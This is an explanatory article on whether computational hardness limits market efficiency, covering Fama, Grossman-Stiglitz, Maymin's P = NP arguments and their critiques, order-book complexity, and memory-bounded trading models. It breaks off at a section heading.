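# Computational complexity limits on market efficiency

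## Efficient markets and hard computational problems

Research on the computational limits of market efficiency combines financial economics with complexity theory, a branch of computer science that developed separately. Financial economists ask whether the price of a share, bond or bet already reflects everything that people could know about its value. Complexity theorists ask which problems no computer could solve in a reasonable time. Working out what a body of information implies is itself a computation, and some computations would take too long for anyone to finish. Since the late 2000s, researchers in both fields have used this fact to argue that some prices can stay wrong even when all the relevant data are public.

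### The efficient market hypothesis

Eugene Fama, in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), called a market efficient when its prices always "fully reflect" available information. The usual explanation is competition between traders. If a signal suggests that a company is worth more than its share price, the traders who notice it buy shares and bid the price up until no profit remains in the signal, as an essay from Chicago Booth describes.

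Fama sorted the evidence by the kind of information involved. In a market with weak-form efficiency, nobody can predict returns from past prices well enough to earn an abnormal profit. Semi-strong efficiency extends the claim to obviously public information, such as earnings announcements and stock splits. Strong-form efficiency also covers private information, so even a company's directors could not profit from what they alone know. Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and only limited evidence against the strong form. He called the full hypothesis extreme and did not expect it to be literally true.

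To test any of this, an economist needs something more exact than "fully reflect". Write Φ for the information in question and z for a security's excess return, meaning its actual return minus the return that investors require for bearing its risk. The market is efficient with respect to Φ if the expected value of z, given Φ, is zero:

E(z | Φ) = 0

It follows that no trading rule that uses only Φ can expect to earn more than the required return.

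Market efficiency is hard to test because nobody observes the required return. Suppose a rule that looks only at past prices earns 12% a year, while a model of risk puts fair compensation at 9%. The prices may have been wrong, or the model may understate the risk, in which case the extra 3% is ordinary compensation for it. Every test of efficiency is therefore also a test of some model of expected returns, and a failed test does not show which is wrong, a difficulty economists call the joint-hypothesis problem. In *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, the finance researcher Philip Maymin (2009) makes a related point about computing, that a computer cannot decide from price data alone whether a strategy's past profit is statistically significant, because significance depends on a model of how prices behave when there is no pattern to find.

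A different objection starts from the cost of information. Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) models a risky asset whose return has two parts, θ and ε. Any trader can pay a cost c to learn θ in advance, but nobody can learn ε. Traders who do not pay try to infer θ from the price. They succeed only partly because the asset's supply also varies randomly, so a high price may reflect a high θ or a low supply.

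Traders switch between paying and not paying until both choices leave them equally well off. As long as some traders end up in each group, the squared correlation between the price and θ is then

1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where a measures the traders' aversion to risk and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. Take n = 1. If ac is 0.1, the squared correlation is about 0.78, and a tenfold fall in the cost raises it to about 0.98. Cheaper information makes for more informative prices, but at any positive cost the price falls short of revealing θ, and the shortfall is what pays the informed traders for their trouble. Grossman and Stiglitz called this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". If supply did not vary at all, the price would give θ away to everyone and nobody would pay for it. But then the price would contain no information, and it would be worth someone's while to pay.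 No equilibrium exists in that case.

In this model, c is a fixed fee for learning a fact. A trader may instead get the data for free and pay only to compute what follows from them. For some problems, the cost of that computation grows so quickly with the amount of data that no trading profit could cover it.

### P, NP and what "hard" means

Complexity theorists judge a problem by how the time needed to solve it grows with the length of the input, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and theorists usually treat such algorithms as feasible. If an algorithm takes n² steps, doubling the input quadruples the work, but if it takes 2ⁿ steps, adding a single item doubles the work. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers a computer can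 check in polynomial time, given a solution.

A small puzzle shows the difference. Let x, y and z each be true or false. Can all four of these conditions hold together?

- x or y or z
- x or y or not z
- not x or y or z
- not x or not y or not z

They can, if x is false, y is true and z is false. Checking this solution means reading each condition once. Finding it by trial takes at most eight attempts, since three variables have 2³ = 8 settings. With 100 variables there are more than 10³⁰ settings, yet checking a proposed one still takes a single pass through the conditions. This problem, with three terms in each condition, is called 3-SAT, where SAT is short for satisfiability. It is in NP, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

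Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives another example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The problem is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Such a group is called a clique, and no known method does much better than trying all the groups of that size.

A fast translation, called a reduction, turns the puzzle above into a clique problem. Each of the twelve terms becomes a dot, and a line joins two dots if their terms come from different conditions and do not contradict each other, as x and "not x" do. Four dots that are all joined to one another represent one term from each condition, and all four terms can be true at once. So the drawing contains a clique of four exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The reduction is fast for any number of conditions, so finding cliques is at least as hard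 as 3-SAT, because anyone with a fast method for cliques would also have one for 3-SAT.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in this way, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT and the clique problem are both NP-complete, as are tens of thousands of others by Fortnow's count. A fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for them all, and P would equal NP.

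Some problems in finance appear to be harder still. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem (the puzzle above has four). A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including deciding who wins when two players take turns setting the variables of a formula.

All these labels concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, then every polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT fails on some formulas, but it might still succeed on nearly all the formulas that people encounter. Some large formulas are easy, such as one with a thousand variables and only ten conditions. Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, software could work perfectly well on the problems people care about, and Maymin grants that modern satisfiability programs often run far faster than the worst case would suggest. Average-case hardness is a stronger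 property, which means that every fast algorithm fails on typical instances drawn from a stated distribution. Cryptographers need this property because a cipher that resists attack only for a few unusual keys would leave most users unprotected. The same issue arises for markets, because traders deal with whatever problems businesses and investors create, and a worst-case theorem doesn't establish whether those problems are hard.

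### Where P versus NP stands in December 2026

Whether P equals NP has been an open question since 1971. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, notes that mathematicians have proved three barriers, each of which rules out a family of possible proofs. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP. Gasarch gives two reasons for this belief in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Many people have looked for fast algorithms for NP-complete problems and failed, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would put all of NP in P. He finds the second reason more persuasive but regards neither as a proof.

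The first ground became weaker in October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-written proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. Many theorists had worked from this hypothesis since 1999. It is the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables requires 2^(cn) steps for some constant c greater than zero. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new running time as roughly 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent, which is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial. If that constant is one and the logarithms are base two, the exponent for a billion variables is still about 0.9n. The algorithm also gives no improvement for some other NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. So the result does not disprove P ≠ NP, but it is a reason not to rely on any precise estimate of how hard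 a problem is.

In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. The proof does not carry over to P and NP, Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. Experts disagree about how soon a proof of P ≠ NP will come. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". Until a proof arrives, any theorem about markets that rests on P ≠ NP is conditional. Even if P = NP, little might change in practice, because the algorithm that showed it could be too slow to use.

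### Two readings of "all available information"

Suppose a security pays one dollar next year if a published formula with ten thousand variables has a solution, and nothing otherwise. Everyone can read the formula today, and it already determines the payoff. What price would be efficient?

On the logical reading, prices reflect everything the data imply, whether or not anyone can work it out. Interest aside, the only efficient prices are then zero and one dollar. On the feasible reading, prices reflect everything a feasible computation can extract from the data. A price of 50 cents may then be efficient if no bounded agent (a trader, forecaster or machine with limited computing time and memory) can tell whether it is too high or too low.

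Fama's paper does not consider computing time, and it contains support for both readings. His mathematics tends to support the logical reading, because the expected value of a return given Φ is a definite number even if no one can calculate it. His remarks on actual investors tend to support the other reading, since he wrote that they may disagree about what news implies and the market is still efficient "unless there are investors who can consistently make better evaluations" than those already in the price.

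The choice of reading can reverse what a hardness result implies about market efficiency. Maymin adopts the logical reading. He considers how hard it is to work out everything that past prices imply, and argues on that basis that markets are weak-form efficient only if P = NP. On the feasible reading, the same difficulty supports the claim that markets are efficient, because traders cannot profit from an implication that nobody can compute. Other researchers have made the feasible reading precise by defining efficiency relative to traders with a stated amount of memory or time.

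Even then, what is feasible for one person may be infeasible for another. For example, the person who published the formula may have built it around a solution she chose in advance. She would then know the payoff without having to solve the formula, and could profit from a 50-cent price that looks unbeatable to the rest of the market.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, defines efficiency relative to an observer. In *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, he calls an agent epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you cannot predict any directional bias in its estimates. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this idea relative efficiency.

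His standard example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligent machine could not be expected to know the exact figure, and its estimate will certainly be off, but you cannot predict in which direction. If you can think of a reason the estimate would be 10% too low, such as the machine forgetting how light hydrogen atoms are, the machine can think of it too and will already have corrected for it.

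The price of a heavily traded share often turns out to have been wrong, but most people have no way to profit from the error. Yudkowsky and Soares wish economists had said "inexploitable prices", because "efficient" can lead people to think that markets must be wise or fair.

The definition can be put in the same form as Fama's condition. Write X for the true value, A for the agent's estimate, and B for everything the observer knows or can work out, including the estimate itself. Relative efficiency then amounts to

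E(X − A | B) = 0

Relative efficiency replaces Fama's Φ with the abilities of a particular observer, so the same agent can be efficient relative to one observer but not to another. The companion's example uses chess moves instead of estimates. An ordinary player cannot spot the errors of former world champion Magnus Carlsen, but the chess program Stockfish can. Relative efficiency is equivalent to the logical reading of market efficiency if the observer has unlimited computing power, and to the feasible reading if the observers are all the bounded agents in the market.

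Yudkowsky argues that we should expect such efficiency from a very capable machine because it could follow any line of thought that you could. This argument is persuasive in the hydrogen atom example. It is weaker in the case of the woman who built a formula around a hidden solution, because she did not find the solution by a line of thought that the machine could repeat. Much of the dispute over whether a superhuman agent could be efficient on every question depends on cases like hers.

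## The claim that markets are efficient only if P = NP

Maymin published his argument in *Algorithmic Finance* in 2011, after circulating drafts from December 2009. He starts from two polls. Gasarch polled 100 theorists for a 2002 article, and only 9 expected P to equal NP. In a survey of finance professors that drew about 650 usable replies, most thought the US stock market was weak-form efficient and only 8% generally disagreed. Maymin argues that these two majorities cannot both be right.

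Maymin splits the efficient market hypothesis into two claims. One is that a pattern in prices vanishes once traders know about it, because they trade on it earlier and earlier. The other is that traders find every such pattern immediately. He takes no position on whether known patterns vanish. He disputes that traders find them all, because he thinks they could do so only if there is little data or if P = NP. His first argument turns the search for a profitable strategy into an NP-complete problem, and his second uses orders on a stock exchange to solve 3-SAT.

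### Four questions about past prices

Suppose there are n past price changes, each up or down. On each day a trader could have been long (gaining if the price rose), short (gaining if it fell) or out of the market, so there are 3ⁿ possible trading records. Maymin first asks whether any of them shows a statistically significant profit after trading costs. Checking one record takes a single pass through the data, but checking them all takes exponential time. Sharing the work among many people helps only for a while, since each new day triples the number of records.

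One of these records is always perfect, with a long position on every up day and a short position on every down day. But a trader cannot follow it without knowing the next price change in advance. Maymin therefore restricts the search to technical strategies, which are fixed rules that set a position from the last t price changes, called the lookback window. For simplicity, he allows only two positions, long and out.

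His second question is whether any such rule makes a statistically significant profit on the past data. Prices alone cannot settle that because of the joint-hypothesis problem. His third question is therefore whether any rule with lookback window t earned more than K, where K is the profit a rule must exceed to count as significant under whatever model the investor accepts.

There are 2^t possible patterns of t days, and a rule can be long or out after each of them, which makes 2^(2^t) rules. That is 16 rules if t is 2 and more than four billion if t is 5. Yet Maymin shows that nobody has to try them all. For each pattern, add up the price changes that came next, counting an up day as +1 and a down day as −1. The best rule is long after every pattern with a positive total and out after the rest. (Maymin's own illustration counts a down day as 0, which must be a slip, since no total could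 then be negative.)

Suppose the price moves like this over ten days: up, up, down, up, up, down, down, up, up, down. With a window of two days, the totals are:

| Last two days | What came next | Total |
|---|---|---|
| up, up | down, down, down | −3 |
| up, down | up, down | 0 |
| down, up | up, up | +2 |
| down, down | up | +1 |

The best rule is to hold a long position after "down, up" or "down, down", which earns 3. A trader who was long on all eight days would have earned nothing.

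This method is fast because the choice for one pattern does not affect the choice for any other. A series of n days contains at most n − t patterns that are followed by another day, so the work stays small even if the window is long. Maymin accepts that if there were only one asset and investors cared only about this question, markets could be efficient even if P ≠ NP. The example shows that a huge number of possible strategies does not by itself make the best one hard to find.

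The fourth question adds more assets and a budget. An investor who cannot borrow chooses among patterns in several assets. Each pattern has a price, which is what the asset costs when the pattern appears, and a gain, which is the return that followed. The question is whether some set of patterns has a total price of at most B and a total gain above K. This is the knapsack problem, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some selection of items, each with a size and a value, fits into a bag and is worth at least a given amount. Maymin concludes that if P ≠ NP, investors cannot answer the fourth question quickly, so some profitable strategies remain undiscovered and the market is inefficient. If P = NP, they can answer it, trade on the answer and make the market efficient.

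Maymin must also assume that the window grows in proportion to the data. If the window has a fixed length, there are only 2^t patterns, and once they have all appeared, new data add nothing to the knapsack. For instance, an investor with n days of prices might test every rule with a window of n/20 days. Maymin predicts that markets become less efficient as price histories get longer or more detailed, and illustrates this with the profits of momentum strategies, which buy recent winners and sell recent losers.

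### Does an efficient market need the best portfolio?

Suppose three patterns appear on the same morning, in shares that cost $6, $5 and $5, and past data suggest gains of $7, $5 and $5. An investor has $10. If she starts with the highest gain per dollar, she buys the $6 share, has $4 left and can afford nothing else, so she gains $7. If she buys the two $5 shares instead, she gains $10. To find the best portfolio she has to compare combinations, and with hundreds of patterns there would be far too many to list.

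But she can see that the shares are mispriced without comparing combinations, because each has a positive expected gain on its own. A second investor with $10 could buy whatever she leaves, and if enough people did the same, prices would rise until the gains were gone. Fama's condition, that each security's expected excess return is zero, does not require anyone to find the best combination of shares to buy with $10.

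In a knapsack, gains simply add up, so no combination is profitable unless at least one item in it is. If the market is efficient, every expected gain is zero, and the answer to the fourth question is no for any positive K. If the market is inefficient in the way the question describes, an investor can discover this by looking at the patterns one at a time. (Some mispricings do exist only in combination, as when a set of bets on a horse race allows a riskless profit although each bet looks reasonable alone. The knapsack problem does not capture these.)

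The gains are only estimates, and several weak patterns could be significant together even though none is significant alone. A defender of Maymin might raise this point, but a statistician can test the patterns together without asking whether one investor could afford them all. The budget makes the problem NP-complete, but it has no bearing on whether the patterns are real.

### How hard is the portfolio problem?

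Even if efficiency did require the best portfolio, investors could usually find it. One method is to work out the best gain for every budget from $0 to $10, considering one more share at a time. For each new share and budget, the investor compares the best gain without the share to the gain from buying it and spending the rest as well as possible on the earlier shares.

| Shares considered | $0–4 | $5 | $6–9 | $10 |
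|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $6 share | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| The $6 share and one $5 share | 0 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| All three | 0 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The last entry comes from buying the second $5 share, which leaves $5. The row above shows that the investor can gain $5 with that money, for a total of $10.

The number of steps is roughly the number of items times the number of possible budgets. For 3,000 patterns and a budget of $1 million, counted in cents, that is 3 × 10¹¹ steps, or about five minutes on a processor that performs a billion steps a second. This does not prove that P = NP, because complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input in digits. Each extra digit in the budget adds one symbol to the input but multiplies the number of steps by ten. The method would be infeasible if prices ran to dozens of digits, but share prices have far fewer.

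A similar table can list the lowest cost of reaching each possible gain, so the problem is hard only if the prices and the gains both have very many digits. The gains cannot be that large in Maymin's simplified market. If each up day counts as 1, a pattern's total gain is at most the number of days in the data, so we can use the table of gains to answer the fourth question in polynomial time. He would need price changes that differ by enormous factors to make the problem hard.

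The task is easier still for an investor who will accept slightly less than the best portfolio, because she can shrink the table by rounding the gains to a coarser unit. A suitable unit guarantees her at least 99% of the best possible gain in polynomial time, however many digits the numbers have. If she can buy fractions of a share, she does not need a table. She buys in order of gain per dollar, taking the $6 share and four-fifths of a $5 share, for a gain of $11. A large fund that has to buy whole items can follow the same order and lose at most the gain on one item, which is trivial if its budget covers thousands.

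Maymin anticipates the objection about approximation. He replies that knowing that 99% of strategies fail is not enough to call a market efficient, because practitioners would place enormous value on finding the rest. But an investor whose portfolio is within 1% of the best has missed at most 1% of the profit. The reply is more persuasive when an almost correct answer is worthless. For example, if a price series only looks random, a trader who has almost the right rule may predict nothing.

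The proof also concerns only the worst case, and Maymin does not show that actual price histories produce hard knapsack problems. Fortnow writes in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that AI and other advances have brought us to "Optiland", a world with most of the benefits of P = NP but where codes remain unbreakable. In such a world, investors could solve nearly every portfolio problem they faced even if P ≠ NP.

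### Fitting the past and predicting the future

All four questions are about what would have made money in the past, whereas weak-form efficiency is about predicting future returns. In the ten-day example, the best rule earned 3. If the eight outcomes in the table had been fair coin tosses, the best rule chosen in hindsight would still have earned 2.25 on average. So a profit of 3 is almost no evidence that the rule will work next week.

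The growing window makes this problem much worse. With 1,000 days of prices and a 50-day window, there are about 10¹⁵ possible patterns, but only 950 stretches of 50 days with another day after them. If prices moved at random, almost certainly no pattern would occur twice. The best rule would then go long after each stretch that happened to come before an up day. It would catch every up day from day 51 on, much like the hindsight record that Maymin excluded at the start, but it could not predict day 1,001, because the pattern before that day would be new.

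Maymin handles all such statistical questions through the choice of K, and he accepts that under some models K is so high that even the best strategy falls short. A K that high is surely right here, since any series, random or not, would yield the same perfect score. But then we already know the answer is no, so again nobody needs to search. A short window makes the statistics more informative, but it limits the number of patterns, and the knapsack stops growing. Maymin defends fixed windows by pointing out that popular momentum strategies look back a set number of months, which is hard to reconcile with windows that lengthen forever.

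### Costs, large polynomials and the case where P = NP

Some economists define efficiency more loosely, so that traders exploit patterns only until further searching would cost more than it earned. Maymin objects that for graduate students and hobbyists the cost of searching is zero or even negative, because they learn from it whatever the result. This may explain why small searches get done, but his theorem concerns searches too large for all the computers on Earth, which volunteers could not complete either.

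Maymin also considers the case where P = NP but the fastest algorithm is too slow to be useful, taking, for example, n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. He argues that investors' combined computing power grows exponentially and will eventually overtake any polynomial, so markets "will ultimately be efficient".

This argument proves too much. If computing power grows exponentially, it can also keep up with some algorithms that take more than polynomial time. In the 3-SAT algorithm from OpenAI's October 2026 result, the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. If the number of variables rose at a steady rate while computing power kept doubling, computers would eventually catch up, although the wait would be absurdly long. By Maymin's reasoning, a market whose hardest problem was of this kind would ultimately be efficient even if P ≠ NP. Investors need to finish the computation in time to trade on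 it, and knowing whether P = NP would not tell us whether they can.

P = NP would not guarantee that markets are efficient. A proof that a fast algorithm exists might not provide the algorithm. Even if traders knew it, they would have to run it and put up enough capital to correct any mispricing it found.

### Solving 3-SAT with orders on an exchange

If efficient markets implied P = NP, it should be possible to use such a market to solve any problem in NP. Maymin tries to show how, assuming that prices reflect past orders as well as past prices, and that traders can place order-cancels-order instructions, which list several trades and cancel the rest as soon as one goes through. Traders can already link two orders in the same security this way. Maymin needs links across up to three different securities, which exchanges do not currently offer, but he sees no reason why they could not do so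 in several decades.

The encoding works as follows. Each variable in a 3-SAT problem becomes a security, with a plain variable standing for an order to buy and a negated variable for an order to sell. Each condition becomes one order-cancels-order instruction. His example has two conditions, "a or b or not c" and "a or not b or d", which become:

1. Buy A, or buy B, or sell C.
2. Buy A, or sell B, or buy D.

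The trader places both instructions at once, each for the smallest allowed number of shares and at a price halfway between the best current bid and offer. Nothing trades immediately, because buyers were offering less than this price and sellers were asking more. The trader waits for a fixed time, cancels whatever is left and sells any holdings. If there is a way to execute all the instructions at a guaranteed overall profit, Maymin writes, an efficient market "ought to be able to find a way to do so". The trader can then tell whether the formula has a solution.

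I don't see why efficiency would oblige anyone to do this. Even if nobody can predict a profit from past prices, other people need not accept whatever trades a person proposes, let alone in a particular combination. The orders also don't reward anyone for finding the right combination. Suppose the best bid for A is $99.90 and the best offer is $100.10, so the trader offers to buy at $100. A seller who accepts receives 10 cents a share more than the best bid whether or not anyone fills the other instruction, so she has no reason to think about the formula.

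The trader could instead offer a prize for filling every instruction consistently, but paying for a solution to the puzzle does not make it any easier to solve. A reader made this point in a comment on *Efficient markets and P vs. NP*, a post on the quantum computing blog The Quantum Pontiff, and described Maymin's argument as a possible case of the "fallacy" that demand creates supply.

If an instruction remains unfilled, the trader learns very little. The formula may have no solution, it may have one that nobody looked for, the trader may not have waited long enough, or the price may have moved away. A method for deciding 3-SAT must distinguish formulas that have no solution from those whose solutions nobody found.

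Filled instructions are no better as evidence, because the encoding does not make the trades consistent. Someone may sell the trader B under the first instruction while someone else buys B from her under the second. Both instructions are then complete, but b would have to be both true and false. The formula "a and not a" has no solution, yet the trader would place one order to buy A and one to sell A, and the market could easily fill both. If trades may contradict each other, any set of conditions allows a complete set of trades, since it is always possible to pick one from each instruction. The reduction from 3-SAT to the clique problem avoids this by never joining x to "not x", but Maymin's orders have no equivalent rule.

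An exchange could add a rule that a purchase of B under any instruction cancels every order to sell B. This would ensure consistency, but early trades could then block later ones. In a large formula, the first few purchases might rule out every complete solution, leaving the trader with some instructions unfilled even though a solution existed. Somebody would still have to search for the right combination before trading, which is the task the market was supposed to perform.

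A simpler encoding would be the security described earlier, which pays a dollar if a formula has a solution. On the logical reading of efficiency, the security's price would reveal the answer. But on that reading, efficiency fails whether or not P = NP. Another reader of the Quantum Pontiff post proposes a derivative that pays out when a given computer program halts. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt, even if P = NP. This does not refute the knapsack argument, which concerns a finite set of past prices. But it shows that requiring the market to solve hard problems does not tie efficiency to P = NP in particular, because one can write contracts on problems of any difficulty.

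The same page has a more sympathetic comment from a reader who says that technical analysis pays his salary. He compares perfect efficiency to absolute zero, which physicists can approach but never reach. He argues that if markets can only approach efficiency, Maymin's theorem would rule out their reaching it but would not show that they have stopped getting closer. *Claims that some people find very interesting*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, is noncommittal and remarks that such points "seem to be rediscovered every ten years or so".

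### The order book and its complexity

Weinberger (2026) argues in *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* that Maymin underestimated the difficulty of the problem. A trader who recognizes a good moment to buy profits only if she later sells at a higher price, so she needs to know whether the market will reach a state in which she can do so. This depends on the order book (the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell at stated prices), which Maymin's first argument leaves out.

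Weinberger proves that some questions about the order book are PSPACE-hard, and so probably harder than the knapsack problem. He builds a computer out of orders. The number of units of a security on sale at a given price acts as a number in the computer's memory. A sell order adds one to it and a buy order subtracts one. If there are no units left at that price, the buy order goes through at a slightly higher price, and the software that places the orders uses this difference to decide which order to send next. A machine that can add one, subtract one and check for zero can carry out any computation, given enough memory. Weinberger concludes that, with limits on the number and size of orders, determining whether a particular order will ever go through is PSPACE-complete.

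The proof requires orders that depend on the price at which earlier orders went through. Most exchanges do not process these, but the software that brokers use to trade baskets of shares does. The proof is also a worst-case result. It shows that someone could set up a chain of orders whose outcome is hard to predict, but not that ordinary trading looks like this. Much of what an outsider would need to know is also secret, and a faster computer would not reveal it. Weinberger cites an estimate that "iceberg" orders, which reveal only part of their size at a time, made up more than a quarter of one day's trading in a major futures contract.

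Weinberger and Maymin reach opposite conclusions from similar mathematics because Maymin uses the logical reading of efficiency and Weinberger uses the feasible one. Weinberger calls a market efficient for a participant who cannot extract anything useful from the available information, and on this definition he finds that "computational efficiency is the norm". He adds that traders with more computing power will see inefficiencies that others cannot.

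### "Almost efficient" markets

Two publications from 2016 take Maymin's theorem as established and examine how far from efficient a market must be if P ≠ NP. Doria and Cosenza (2016), whose chapter title calls it "a beautiful theorem", replace his market with a simpler one, in which a trader makes k moves, each a purchase or a sale, and every sequence of moves leads to a gain or a loss. A logical formula with k variables represents such a market if it is true for exactly the winning sequences. They call the market efficient if a polynomial-time program can find a winning sequence.

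Doria and Cosenza define a market as a formula that lists winning sequences joined by "or", and anybody can read a winning sequence off such a list. Finding one is hard only if the formula is a list of conditions that must all hold, as in 3-SAT, which is the form their algorithm takes as input. So the equivalence with P = NP depends on assuming that traders encounter the market as a list of conditions.

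O'Donnell's algorithm dates from 1979. It goes through a list of all polynomial-time programs, running each on the formula and checking the output, until one produces a solution. If P ≠ NP, every program on the list fails on some formula, but a program near the top might work on all formulas up to some gigantic length. In that case the algorithm seldom has to go far down the list, and its running time is n raised to a power that grows extremely slowly with n. Doria and Cosenza call a market almost efficient if this algorithm can find its winning strategies.

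They show that almost efficient markets exist if primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak set of axioms about whole numbers, cannot prove that P ≠ NP. Nobody knows whether this condition is true. *On the O'Donnell Algorithm for NP-Complete Problems* (da Costa and Doria, 2016) studies the algorithm in more detail and has a section on almost efficient markets.

"Almost" has a technical meaning here that is of little practical use to traders. A useful program 200 binary digits long could have around 2²⁰⁰ others ahead of it on the list, and the algorithm would have to run them all first. A market can therefore be almost efficient in this sense even though no trader could find its winning strategies.

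### Efficiency against competition

Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP*, applies similar reasoning to price-fixing. Firms that agree to keep prices high each have an incentive to undercut the others, so the agreement lasts only if they can detect and punish cheating. Maymin argues that detecting cheating is computationally hard. If a firm's sales fall, the cause may be a rival's cheating or lower demand.

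In Maymin's model, several firms sell different products over many periods. They can see one another's prices and sales, but sales contain random noise and no firm observes the underlying state of demand. He proves that planning an agreement, detecting violations and choosing the best punishment are all NP-hard in general, whereas a firm can respond to its rivals' current prices in polynomial time. In his main theorem, he shows that if P = NP, firms that care enough about future profits can sustain collusion, but if P ≠ NP and an additional assumption holds, collusion collapses and prices fall to the competitive level.

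The additional assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect cheating noticeably better than a coin toss on the data the market generates. This is average-case hardness of the kind cryptographers use, and Maymin acknowledges that it is strictly stronger than P ≠ NP. He argues that it still holds for nearly all possible demand patterns, except those with some special simplifying structure. His NP-hardness proof cannot support that claim, because it shows only that hard cases exist. Complexity theorists do not know how to derive average-case hardness from P ≠ NP for any problem in NP, so if Maymin's argument worked, it would resolve a major open question.

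A more basic problem is that prices in the model are public. To prove that detection is hard, Maymin constructs a market in which all the firms agree to charge the same price whatever the state of demand. Deciding whether any state of demand could explain the sales figures is then as hard as 3-SAT. But the firms can catch a cheat without solving that problem, by checking whether everyone charged the agreed price.

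His introductory example has the same difficulty. Two firms agree to charge 7 when demand is high and 4 when it is low, and one of them charges 5.5. This breaks the agreement whether demand is high or low, yet Maymin says that the other firm cannot be sure it is cheating because it does not observe demand. A firm could hide its cheating by charging 4 when demand was high, but since no firm observes demand, it is unclear how they could follow such an agreement at all. Maymin concedes that firms in simple markets might collude through an easy rule such as matching the leader's price, but replies that complex markets have no obvious price to agree on.

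He also shows that firms can sustain some degree of collusion if they are sufficiently patient and can identify cheating correctly more than half the time. Maymin concludes that NP-hardness may not protect competition in practice, and he expects AI systems to make collusion more common because they are good at finding approximate solutions. In 2011 he had argued that approximation makes little difference to market efficiency.

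As early evidence, he cites experiments in which pricing software learned to keep prices high without instructions to collude, and a study that found a 9% rise in margins at German petrol stations after they adopted pricing algorithms. Some of the experiments used Q-learning, a fairly simple method of trial and error. If a program like that can learn to collude, collusion may not require solving any NP-hard problem. In July 2026 Marginal Revolution quoted the new paper's abstract in the post *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* and filed it under "Claims…" without further argument.

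Maymin combines the 2011 and 2026 theorems into what he calls an impossibility result, that no market can be both informationally efficient and competitive. He reasons that efficiency requires P = NP and competition requires P ≠ NP. But he has shown only that a collusive outcome is possible if P = NP, not that competition requires P ≠ NP. In repeated games of this kind, the competitive outcome remains possible too, because a firm that expects its rivals to compete in every period does best to compete as well. The claim that efficiency requires P = NP depends on the 2011 paper. If an efficient market does not have to solve knapsack problems or fill orders that encode 3-SAT, it can be efficient even if P ≠ NP, and there is no conflict with competition.

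## Efficiency against traders with limited memory or time

Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, gave a precise form to Weinberger's idea that a market can be efficient for one trader and not for another. They call a market efficient with respect to resources S, such as an amount of memory or computing time, if no strategy that uses only S can make a profit. This is relative efficiency where the observer is a class of strategies.

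### Trading on a repeating pattern

The model has one security whose daily returns repeat the same pattern forever, perhaps because of the seasons or an electoral cycle. A memory-m strategy uses only the last m returns to decide each day whether to buy, sell or stay out. It gains a point when it predicts the direction of the price correctly and loses a point when it is wrong, whatever the size of the move.

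Trading also changes the pattern, because a purchase lowers that day's return by 1 and a sale raises it by 1. Correct predictions therefore push returns towards zero, and mistakes push them further from zero.

Suppose the pattern is −2, 2, −2, 2, −2, 2, 3 and the trader remembers two days. After a return of −2 and then 2, the next return is −2 twice and 3 once, so her best choice is to sell whenever she sees that pair. She is right on the first six days of the pattern and wrong on the seventh.

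| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original returns | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| After one round of trading | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| After two rounds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Her trading has flattened six days and turned the seventh into a spike, which further trading does not remove. She now does best to buy after two flat days, because buying on a flat day loses her nothing under the model's scoring. This cuts the spike to 4 but pushes days 3 to 6 down to −1. In the following round she does best to sell after two small falls, which brings back the zeros and the 5. If she doesn't trade when she has nothing to gain, the market alternates between these two patterns forever. A trader who remembered six days could recognize day 7, buy only then, and remove the spike in five rounds.

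The 2009 draft calls this a bubble, but in a 2010 revision Hasanhodzic and colleagues call it a spike. "Spike" is the better word because the model includes no underlying value for the price to exceed. They report that spikes also often arose from random patterns, including a 20-day pattern that became a spike after 16 rounds of trading with a three-day memory.

### Profits for longer memories

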